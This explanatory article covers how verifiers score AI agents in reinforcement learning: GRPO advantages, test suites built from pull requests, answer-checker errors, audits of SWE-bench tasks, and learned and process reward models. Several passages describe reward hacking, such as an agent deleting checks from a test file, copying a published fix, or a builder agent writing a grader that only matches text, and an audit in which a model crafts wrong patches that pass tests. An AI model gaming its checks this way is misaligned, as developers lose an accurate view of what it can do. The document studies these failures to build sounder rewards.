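# Learned verifiers and hand-written graders in reinforcement learning for AI agents

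## What a verifier does in agent training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models now use it to train agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. The verifier is the component that turns an attempt into a reward. It may be a hand-written program, such as a suite of unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected one), or another trained model. The model being trained is called the policy, and the full record of one attempt, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final state, is called a trajectory.

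The choice of verifier matters because the reward is the only information about success that the policy receives. A developer may want a program that works, reads well and resists attack, but the update depends on a single number. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that tests, rubrics and reward models are all computable approximations of what a person intended. The proxy reward is the score used for training, while a reference reward is a more trusted score of the same outputs, used only for measurement.

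### The training loop

Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems and that *TRACE* (2026) describes as a typical basis for training agents. One round runs as follows. The trainer draws a batch of tasks, and for each task the current policy produces a group of G attempts: 64 in the original experiments, 16 in *DAPO* (2025), a later open-source system. The verifier scores every attempt. The trainer then computes an advantage for each one, which measures how far it scored above or below its own group:

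$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i. The update raises the probability of every token (the word fragments that a language model produces) in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. A clip keeps the steps small. With the common setting of 0.2, there is no further gain from raising a favoured token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value, so a token at 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before the clip takes effect. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second model, the critic, to estimate an attempt's expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

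Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at one task and the verifier accepts two, giving those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54.

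If the verifier accepts all eight attempts or rejects all eight, every reward equals the group mean and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to keep the quotient defined. The advantage is then zero for every attempt, and the policy learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* shows that such groups become more common as training proceeds, because the policy solves more tasks on every one of its attempts. It therefore keeps sampling until the batch holds only groups with mixed results. Adding this step to the recipe raised the score on a 2024 American mathematics contest from 42 to 50. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to agents that search for information.

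A single wrong verdict can create a learning signal in a group that should have none. If all eight attempts fail and the verifier mistakenly accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, larger than that of either success in the example above, and the group's entire learning signal comes from the mistake. The formula also gives extra weight to rare outcomes in general. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions that the policy gets right on nearly all or almost none of its attempts, and some variants of GRPO drop the division for similar reasons.

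### What changes when the policy is an agent

When a model answers a mathematics question, the episode ends after one response. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) contrast this with agents, which observe only part of their environment's state, act, and then continue from the state their action has changed. Their actions can fetch information or change files, databases or settings.

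*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a terminal agent trained at the Chinese company Tencent. The agent operates a real command line in an isolated cloud machine and can make 300 or more tool calls per task. It may have to search through hundreds of saved versions of a program for the one that introduced a defect, repair the defect and prove that the repair works. When the agent finishes or uses up its allowance, the trainer runs tests that the agent has not seen, records the reward and discards the machine.

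The reward thus comes very late. In the formal statement of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), only the last token of the trajectory receives a reward, and every token before it receives zero. GRPO, in an extension that *StraTA* (2026) sets out, assigns the result of the trajectory to all of its actions. This is crude, because if an agent deletes the wrong file at turn 40, restores it at turn 60 and passes the tests at turn 200, the update reinforces the deletion as strongly as the recovery. As *TRACE* observes, the final reward does not identify which turns made success more likely.

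Yang and colleagues report that a single batch of attempts takes hundreds of machine-hours, while a pass/fail verdict gives only one bit of information per trajectory. Their first training run on such verdicts never improved on the starting model. They then rewarded the number of individual checks that passed, and trained a critic with PPO to spread the credit over the trajectory. The share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. They also filtered the pool of tasks and fixed numerical instability, so the gain does not measure the effect of the finer reward alone. A process reward model, which scores the steps of an attempt as well as its result, can also get more signal from a trajectory. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps.

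Acting on a real environment creates a further difficulty, arguably a more serious one for verifier design. Tests for coding tasks usually run on the final state of the code and don't show how the agent reached it. An agent with a command line may be able to read the fix in a later version stored in the project's history, find the published fix on the web, or edit the test files and the script that runs them. A policy that can only return text has little such access. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists this kind of access as one of four places where errors enter the training loop, along with wrong reference answers, faulty answer extraction, and defects in the checker itself.

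### Who fixed the criterion, and what applies it

Surveys tend to sort verifiers by mechanism. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic checks by tools such as compilers and tests, comparisons with a reference solution, and learned evaluators. This classification helps engineers choose a reward, but it gives little information about where the standard of success came from. Every verifier has a criterion, set by somebody or something, and a mechanism that applies it to an attempt. Discussions of "learned" and "hand-written" rewards often don't separate the criterion from the mechanism.

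| Verifier | Who fixed the criterion | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Programmers who wrote the tests, or a model that generated them | Code |
| State checker (a script that inspects the final files, database or settings) | The author of the task | Code |
| Reward model | People who compared or rated outputs, and whoever wrote their instructions | A trained model, usually by giving a score directly |
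| Process reward model | People who labelled individual steps, or a procedure that inferred the labels | A trained model that scores each step |
| Judge | The author of the prompt, with the model's earlier training filling the gaps | A language model that writes a verdict, usually after reasoning |
| Rubric (a list of weighted criteria for one task) | Experts or a model that drew up the list | A judge, item by item |

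The columns vary independently. The Qwen Team take their tests from GitHub pull requests, which are code changes submitted to real projects. The pipeline keeps a set of tests only if it fails on the code before the change and passes on the code after it. Programmers set this criterion while maintaining their own software, without intending to train an AI agent. Yang and colleagues use an automatic process that extends solved tasks into longer ones and adjusts the tests to match. In both cases, plain code decides whether the agent's work passes. A physician's rubric for a medical question is as hand-made as any test, but a language model applies it.

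Replacing code with a trained model therefore changes the right-hand column but does not determine the middle one. Some evidence also suggests that the middle column matters for accuracy. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept too much or reject too much depends on what it checks and who built it, and that its family predicts this poorly.

### Errors and reward hacking

Gupta and Joshi define a verifier's false-positive rate as the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, and its false-negative rate as the share of correct attempts that it rejects. They judge whether an attempt is correct by the reward that the designer intended.

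A training task might ask an agent to repair a program whose date function rejects 29 February in every year. The verifier would run two tests. The first checks that the function accepts 29 February 2024. The second checks that it returns an error message with a particular wording for 29 February 2023, which does not exist.

An agent that rewrites the leap-year rule correctly but phrases the error message differently fails the second test, which is a false negative. The Qwen Team found real cases of this, including tests that required a typo in the output. An agent that adds an exception for only the single date in 2024 passes both tests, which is a false positive because the function will still reject 29 February 2028. A third agent that deletes the checks from the test file passes without repairing anything if the verifier runs the edited file.

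The deletion is reward hacking, meaning that the policy raises the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended task. The Qwen Team treat reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the agent exploits a weakness rather than merely benefiting from a gap in the tests. The boundary is less firm than this suggests. The exception for 2024 might be a clumsy guess or a deliberate fit to a test the agent had read, and the update reinforces it equally either way.

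An agent that finds the published repair online and copies it is harder to classify, because whether rewarding it is an error depends on what the reward was for. The copied code is correct, which satisfies a designer who cares only about the code but not one who wants the policy to learn debugging. The Qwen Team count such attempts as hacks. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about mathematics, where a right answer reached through invalid steps is a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

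The example also shows the difference between faults in the criterion and faults in its application. Code applies its rule the same way each time, so the overly strict error-message check and the missing years are specification errors, which would remain even if the verifier ran perfectly. In their audit of training tasks, Yang and colleagues give the largest single weight, 20%, to agreement between the instruction and the tests. A judge told to "check that the function handles leap years" has a better criterion than the two tests do, but it may still misread the code, so it can make errors in both columns of the table.

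A verifier's low error rate can be misleading on difficult tasks. If a policy solves 5 attempts in 100, and the verifier accepts all five but also 5% of the failures, it accepts almost as many wrong attempts as correct ones. Nearly half of the positive rewards then go to failures, even though the verifier would look accurate in most audits. How much these errors damage the policy depends largely on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

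### The bitter lesson

People who favour learned verifiers can appeal to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The essay argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding into their systems and gained in the short term, but then lost to approaches that scaled up search and learning. Sutton concludes that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. However, the essay is about knowledge inside the agent and does not discuss who should define success, which the rules had already settled in chess and Go.

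If the lesson applies to verifiers, it would suggest that test suites and checking scripts are one more form of built-in human knowledge, and that trained models will replace them. Whether it applies depends on two questions. The first is whether learning the verifier removes hand-engineering, meaning the human decisions that determine what counts as success for a task, a domain or a training run. The second is whether a learned verifier makes the reward easier to exploit.

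## Hand-written graders: tests, answer checkers and their errors

A test suite usually grades a coding agent's work, and a learned verifier would have to replace it. AI developers obtain these suites automatically and in bulk from pull requests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba uses.

### How a software task is made

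Chen and colleagues began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They dropped the very large ones and those without tests, and favoured those linked to an issue (a bug report or feature request). This left about a million.

For each of these, a language model splits the merged change into a fix patch, which changes the program, and a test patch, which changes its tests. The pipeline restores the project to its state before the fix and applies only the test patch. The text of the issue becomes the agent's instruction.

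A building agent, a language model with a command line, then installs the software the project depends on. It works inside a Docker container, an isolated package of software that starts in the same state each time. The agent also writes the grader, a script that runs the relevant tests and returns zero for success or another number for failure. These scripts average 28 lines. If there is no simple way to run the project's tests, the agent may write a new one.

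The pipeline then checks that the script fails on the old code and passes once the fix patch is in place. If either check fails, the agent sees the result and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, the agent could build 94% of tasks with these retries, up from 82.6% without them.

A building agent can satisfy this rule without testing anything. A script that only searches the source files for a line from the fix will fail before the change and pass after it, without ever running the program. Chen and colleagues found such a script for a Scala project. They now have a language model read every script before training starts and reject those that match text instead of executing code, so this supposedly rule-based reward also depends on a learned verifier. On their benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a script that distinguished the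 code before the fix from the code after it in 85.6% of cases, but in only 75.6% when they excluded text-matching scripts. The same exclusion lowered the score of their own specially trained builder by about 4 points.

The process yielded 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects. For comparison, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, with tests that experts had validated. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that produced 100,000 tasks, using one agent to set up the environment, one to create the tests and one to write the problem description.

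### What the validation leaves open

The before-and-after check runs the tests on only two programs, the old code and the maintainers' repair, so it doesn't show how the tests treat the other programs that a policy writes. The two-test suite from the leap-year example would pass this check despite both its faults, because the old code fails its tests and a correct repair with the expected error message passes them.

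The check also does not use the instruction, so, as *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges, it does not guarantee that the tests match what the agent was asked to do. Some tasks referred to private Slack discussions that no agent could read, and others tested a function unrelated to the description.

The Qwen team therefore added another model-based filter, an agent that explores the container, reads the tests and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests fit it. The team compared the agent's verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the judge finds). The scores were 91 to 95 out of 100 for clarity and 75 to 81 for the fit between instruction and tests. On fit, the judge did best when it could also see the reference patch. Training on the filtered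 tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

The filter also changed how the team interprets difficulty. Tasks that the policy never solved were faulty much more often than tasks it solved often. A trainer who keeps unsolved tasks because they look hard therefore also keeps some that no correct repair can pass.

### Which way the errors run

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers for mathematics. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four training sets, collected two responses to each question, and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 labels, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators.

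On the responses of the strongest model in the study, the checkers' precision was at least 0.99, so an accepted answer was almost always correct. Their average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, though the recall of the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, fell to 0.78 on the hardest dataset. On general-science questions, precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but recall was only 0.35 to 0.58, which means the checker with the lowest recall rejected about two in three correct answers.

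The correct answers that checkers reject are often written in ordinary forms. One checker marked 45° wrong where the reference was π/4, although the question asked for an angle. In another case, the checker failed to match n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, the number of ways to choose four points from n, with the same quantity written as a binomial coefficient in the reference. Huang and colleagues also found lower recall on responses from stronger models, which they attribute to harder questions that only those models can solve. A checker that was adequate at the start of a project may therefore accept a smaller share of correct answers as the model improves.

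Many of these errors come from how the checker is configured. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all provably equal to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of the answers. The audit also found a rare case of a checker accepting wrong answers. When the reference is 10,000 or larger, it accepts an answer that is off by one, presumably because of a tolerance meant for rounding.

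Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that added tests to HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, until it had 80 times as many. Measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%, because programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

Answer checkers tend to reject correct responses because a right answer can take many forms, while a wrong one seldom matches the reference answer by accident. Test suites that check behaviour tend to accept incorrect programs because they try only a few inputs, and a program that handles those properly passes whatever it does on others. Other tests require a particular function name or message, so they can reject correct programs in the same way that an answer checker rejects a right answer in an unexpected form. Software projects contain both kinds of test, often in the same file.

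### Audits of benchmark tests

The best-studied suites belong to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from 12 Python projects. Two audits examined it from opposite sides.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for tests that accept incorrect patches. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass. In later rounds, it used logs of failed attempts to look for gaps in the tests. The audit ran each patch in the task's own container and counted a task as hackable if at least one patch passed. It found 14 of 49 tasks (28.5%) hackable, nine of them after a single round. On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, one attempt per task succeeded on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result.

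The figure is the share of tasks on which a determined attacker finds some wrong patch that passes, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attempt is a false positive. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 42%. The container run shows only that the tests accept the patch, and Rajan describes no equally firm check that every accepted patch is wrong.

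Rajan also compared the scores of 134 published model submissions on the two groups of tasks. At equal difficulty, as rated by human engineers, the models solved 14 percentage points more of the hackable tasks than of the robust ones. Weak tests that let wrong patches through would produce such a gap. However, every model faced the same 14 hackable and 35 robust tasks, so the large number of models doesn't rule out that the 14 were easier in some way the ratings missed.

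*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found a serious fault in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Tests that insist on specific implementation details affected 35.5% of the tasks, and tests that check for functions the description never mentions affected 18.8%. The remaining faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

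One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the instruction never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails on import. In another task, the original change fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

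OpenAI chose tasks that models often fail, and tests that accept too much would rarely be among them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of all 500 tasks are faulty. Together with Rajan's result, it also qualifies the rule that tests err towards acceptance. The same benchmark contains many tests that are too loose and many that are too strict, and an audit mostly finds the kind it was designed to look for.

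In training, overly strict tests can also reward a policy for remembering the original fix, while a policy that programs equally well but doesn't remember it gets no reward. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

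In the same document OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation because it estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the faulty tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, though it used a different standard from OpenAI's.

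These are evaluation benchmarks, and their makers reviewed them more carefully than anyone can review 800,000 training tasks. Training suites built from the same kind of pull request seem unlikely to be cleaner.

### Training on leaky tests

An audit shows what a test suite would accept, but not how training on that suite affects a policy. Rajan identified the missing experiment as training once on the faulty tasks and once on repaired ones, with everything else equal. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a version of this experiment on small programming problems and registered the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

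The problems come from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same 250 exercises, for 400 steps and with five random seeds per condition. In one condition, an attempt received the reward if it passed the original, leaky tests. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests, which replaced the originals. Zhang also used the extra tests to score both groups of models on 292 held-out exercises.

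The models trained with the leaky tests earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward. On the held-out problems they scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Judged by the training curve alone, the leaky condition would have looked clearly better, even though the extra reward came with no matching difference in ability.

Zhang then checked all 2,821 rewarded attempts that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Of these, 47.57% contained code that was really wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input that the exercise did not allow. The initial estimate of the share with wrong code was 68.84%, which fell as the audit found more such cases. The larger test suite is therefore imperfect too, and counting every disagreement between the two suites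 as a real error would have roughly doubled the number of errors.

Zhang's evidence suggests that the wrong code did so little damage because training did not teach the models new ways to pass. The share of false positives among the rewarded attempts was about as high in the first steps as at the end. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and a search for deliberate tricks found none. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass within a group, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so the update does not favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted attempt, every accepted attempt was a false positive, but this share did not grow. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, although a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

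The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, wrote single functions and had no files or tools to interfere with. They also learned little in either condition, gaining between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems, which left limited room for a difference to appear. On held-out exercises that also had leaky tests, the leaky condition fell 1.6 points behind for one model, but another model showed the reverse. The experiment shows that a substantial false-positive rate can be nearly harmless, but does not establish this for a large agent in an open environment, where the policy may look up solutions or alter the tests.

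The leaks can be predicted before training. Zhang drew 16 attempts per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Ranking the exercises by this count gave a similar order to ranking them by the false positives later rewarded in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the exercises marked as leaky by this measure, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

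### When a model writes the tests

A natural way to fix a loose test suite is to add tests, which a language model can write at scale. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks that the audit had marked for repair. For each wrong patch that the existing tests had accepted, one model wrote a test intended to catch it, and a second model read the test and judged whether it would. The second model judged 10 of the 11 tasks repaired.

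Rajan then ran the tests from 8 of the 24 approved test-patch pairings on the reference patch, the known correct repair. Six failed, one worked as intended, and one could not run for technical reasons. The judge's reasoning about what each test would check if it ran was sensible. But one test imported a class incorrectly and could never have run properly. Another was written as if a function called escape decoded HTML symbols, but the function encodes them.

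Rajan next added a gate that runs every new test on the reference patch before the judge sees it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference patch failed 65 (61.9%). The automated repair was meant to fix suites that accepted some wrong programs, but adding those 65 tests would have made the suites reject the reference patch and every other correct one.

With the gate in place and further attempts allowed, the loop reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired for $3.60. It would have reported 3 without the further attempts. The 9 repairs are only partly verified, because the gate runs each new test to confirm that it accepts the correct patch, but the judge alone decides whether the test would reject the wrong one.

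The same defect is less of a danger in Chen and colleagues' pipeline, because their before-and-after rule already discards any script that fails on the reference repair. A runnable test can still pass this rule and be wrong in a subtler way, for instance by fitting the details of the original patch too closely. Both cases depend on a correct human repair to check against. Without one, no equally easy check would have exposed the 65 bad tests.

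### The case for hand-written graders

Hand-written graders can still be a good choice despite these problems. Running a test suite takes much less compute than using a large model as a judge, and it needs no human labels during training. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made this kind of reward popular in 2025, was trained with rule-based rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its developers chose rules because they resist reward hacking. That reason still carries weight, and Gupta and Joshi call the choice sound, although their own survey includes deterministic checkers that policies learned to game.

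Engineers can also inspect and edit the rules. An engineer can read a 28-line script, find the line that requires get_annotation and delete it. The grader then treats every other attempt exactly as before, which retraining a model on a few corrected examples can't guarantee. Code gives the same result each time it grades the same attempt, except when tests depend on the operating system or the version of Python. A false positive therefore recurs until someone fixes it, but this also makes it possible to find. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst suites in Zhang's experiment removes about half of the false positives by volume.

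Proof checkers such as Lean are close to perfect graders of formal proofs. They verify every step, so an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. Specification errors remain, because a checker can't establish that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five proof benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

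Finding the faults takes the most work. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems it audited. That comes to more than 5,900 individual reviews for one benchmark, and the first 5,000 or so missed at least 82 faulty tasks. No one can review 807,693 tasks this way, so Chen and colleagues use a model to judge the quality of each task. The model was right on 78.72% of a set of tasks that people had labelled.

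## Trained reward models and process reward models

A trained reward model scores an attempt without running any tests. To build one, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number. The model gives this score without writing any reasoning first, which makes it a discriminative verifier. Developers train it on either individually labeled attempts or preferences between two attempts, and each kind of data has its own loss, the quantity that training reduces.

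### Training on labels and on pairs

Let r(τ) be the model's score for an attempt τ, and let the label y be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) converts the score into a probability of success, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\,y \log \sigma(r(\tau)) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(r(\tau)))\,\big]$$

Sometimes the developer knows only that one attempt, τ⁺, is better than another, τ⁻. Training then uses the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons, which takes the difference between the two scores and converts it into the probability that τ⁺ wins:

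$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big)$$

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies this form to pairs of agent trajectories that start from the same task.

Suppose a reward model scores a successful repair at 2.0 and a failed one at 1.0. The score difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313, which is fairly low because the successful repair has the higher score. The cross-entropy loss is also low for the successful repair, at 0.127, but it is 1.313 for the failed one because the model gives that repair a 73% probability of success. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but raise the cross-entropy loss on the failed repair to about 11.

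A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can rank attempts even if its scores can't be read as probabilities. This is often harmless in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any shift shared by all attempts at a task. It causes problems if a trainer compares scores across tasks or accepts every attempt above a fixed threshold.

### SWE-RM: a reward model trained on test results

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a reward model for coding agents. They had two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt tasks from four public collections. The models worked through OpenHands and SWE-agent, two scaffolds (software that gives a model its tools and returns the results of using them). The attempts produced over 400,000 trajectories of up to 100 turns each, and about 100,000 of these trajectories were usable.

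Each trajectory is labeled resolved or unresolved according to its task's tests. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved, because the tests for such tasks are often too strict. This filter doesn't catch tests that are too loose, but the team expects a large and varied dataset to average out the remaining errors. That seems plausible for random errors, but if many test suites cover too few inputs, the reward model may learn to accept partial repairs.

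SWE-RM reads the whole trajectory and the final patch, then answers YES or NO with a single token. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Whole trajectories require a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Only 12.5% of the trajectories fit in a window of 32,000 tokens, the usual size for earlier models of this kind, while 99.5% fit in 128,000 tokens.

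Developers often evaluate a reward model by having it choose the best of several attempts. With 32 attempts per task, SWE-RM raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. However, Shum and colleagues found that selecting attempts well does not guarantee a useful training reward. Two early versions of SWE-RM improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but training went smoothly with the first and became unstable and collapsed with the second.

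Choosing the best attempt depends only on the highest score, but a training update uses every score in the group. Suppose two correct attempts score 0.9 and 0.2, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.7. Selection picks a correct attempt. But GRPO compares each score with the group mean, which is 0.65, so it reinforces both wrong attempts and discourages the second correct one.

Shum and colleagues therefore use two further metrics. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. It is 0.5 in the example above, no better than chance. Expected calibration error measures how well scores work as probabilities of success. It sorts trajectories into ten bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its success rate. If trajectories scored around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, their bin has a gap of about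 0.3. The version that collapsed had an AUC 0.095 lower than the other version's and about three times the calibration error.

This comparison shows that selection skill is not enough, but not which of the two other properties matters, because the failed version was worse on both. The theoretical case for calibration also rests on a simple update that multiplies by the raw score, but the training runs used GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Like GRPO, it normalises rewards within each group, which cancels some calibration errors. The AUC figure also doesn't measure exactly what training needs, because it pools 16,000 trajectories from 500 tasks. A model can therefore improve it by recognising easy tasks, even if it can't rank attempts at the same task.

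Both properties improved with more training data. A model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones.

### What the learned score adds to the tests

In the main training experiment, the reward combined the test result with SWE-RM's score s, which lies between 0 and 1:

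$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

Tests provide both the reward model's labels and part of the reward. A passing attempt earns at least 1 and a failing attempt earns at most 1, so the learned score mainly distinguishes between attempts with the same test result.

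With this hybrid reward, the trained policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained on tests alone. The policy attempted each task once, so the 3-point gain is 15 more tasks solved out of 500. The hybrid reward also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on the learned score alone improved faster at first but did worse later. On the other four benchmarks, it finished roughly level with the policy trained on tests alone. Training with a poorly calibrated reward model gave much worse results, with the policy solving 15.0% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 30.0% when trained on tests alone.

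Part of the gain probably comes from groups in which every attempt fails. The hybrid reward gives a signal in these groups, where tests alone give none. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales up even tiny score differences into advantages of normal size. It is unknown whether SWE-RM ranks these failures sensibly, since AUC only compares successes with failures.

In their survey of rewards for software tasks, Masud and colleagues similarly recommend using execution as the main reward and learned scores as a supplement. They describe a stricter method, Posterior-GRPO, which adds a learned score for the quality of the reasoning only when the code passes its tests. This prevents a failing attempt from earning reward through a high learned score, but groups with no successful attempts still provide no training signal.

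### Scoring each step

SWE-RM gives one score per trajectory, whereas a process reward model scores each step and needs training labels that indicate which steps were good.

People can label every step of an attempt by hand, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this prohibitively expensive at scale. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection for mathematics, are also wrong.

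Developers can also estimate a step's value by sampling. They return to the state after the step, let the policy finish the task several times from there, and count how many of these continuations succeed. An agent repairing the leap-year function might produce the following estimates from eight continuations per state:

| State | Continuations that pass the tests | Estimated value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
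| Start of the task | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | |
| Turn 1: the agent runs the program and finds the faulty function | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Turn 2: it deletes a file that the program needs | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Turn 3: it restores the file | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +0.375 |
| Turn 4: it rewrites the leap-year rule | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.375 |

The deletion now counts against the agent, even if the attempt passes in the end.

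With eight continuations, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the gain at turn 1 could easily be due to chance. The estimates also take a lot of computation. For an attempt of 300 turns, eight continuations from every turn come to 2,400 partial attempts. If each runs to turn 300, the agent takes about 359,000 further turns, roughly 1,200 times the length of the original attempt. The trainer must also be able to restore the machine to its exact state after each turn. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, consider the method impractical for long agent tasks.

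A cheaper option is to have another model produce the labels, but the labels then inherit that model's errors. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several systems that do this, including AURORA, which combines the results of several prompts and adds a reverse check.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) proposes learning step scores from expert demonstrations when no outcome reward exists. Training alternates between updating a reward model to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of all earlier policies and updating the policy to maximise the new reward. The method requires demonstrations that meet the conditions for success, but nobody has to list those conditions.

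### Predicting the result before an attempt ends

A step value also forecasts how likely the attempt is to succeed from that point on. An accurate forecast would let a trainer stop hopeless attempts early. OpenHands Critic, a model trained for coding agents, learns to make such forecasts without sampling continuations. Its training moves the prediction at each step towards the prediction at the next step, and the final target is the test result.

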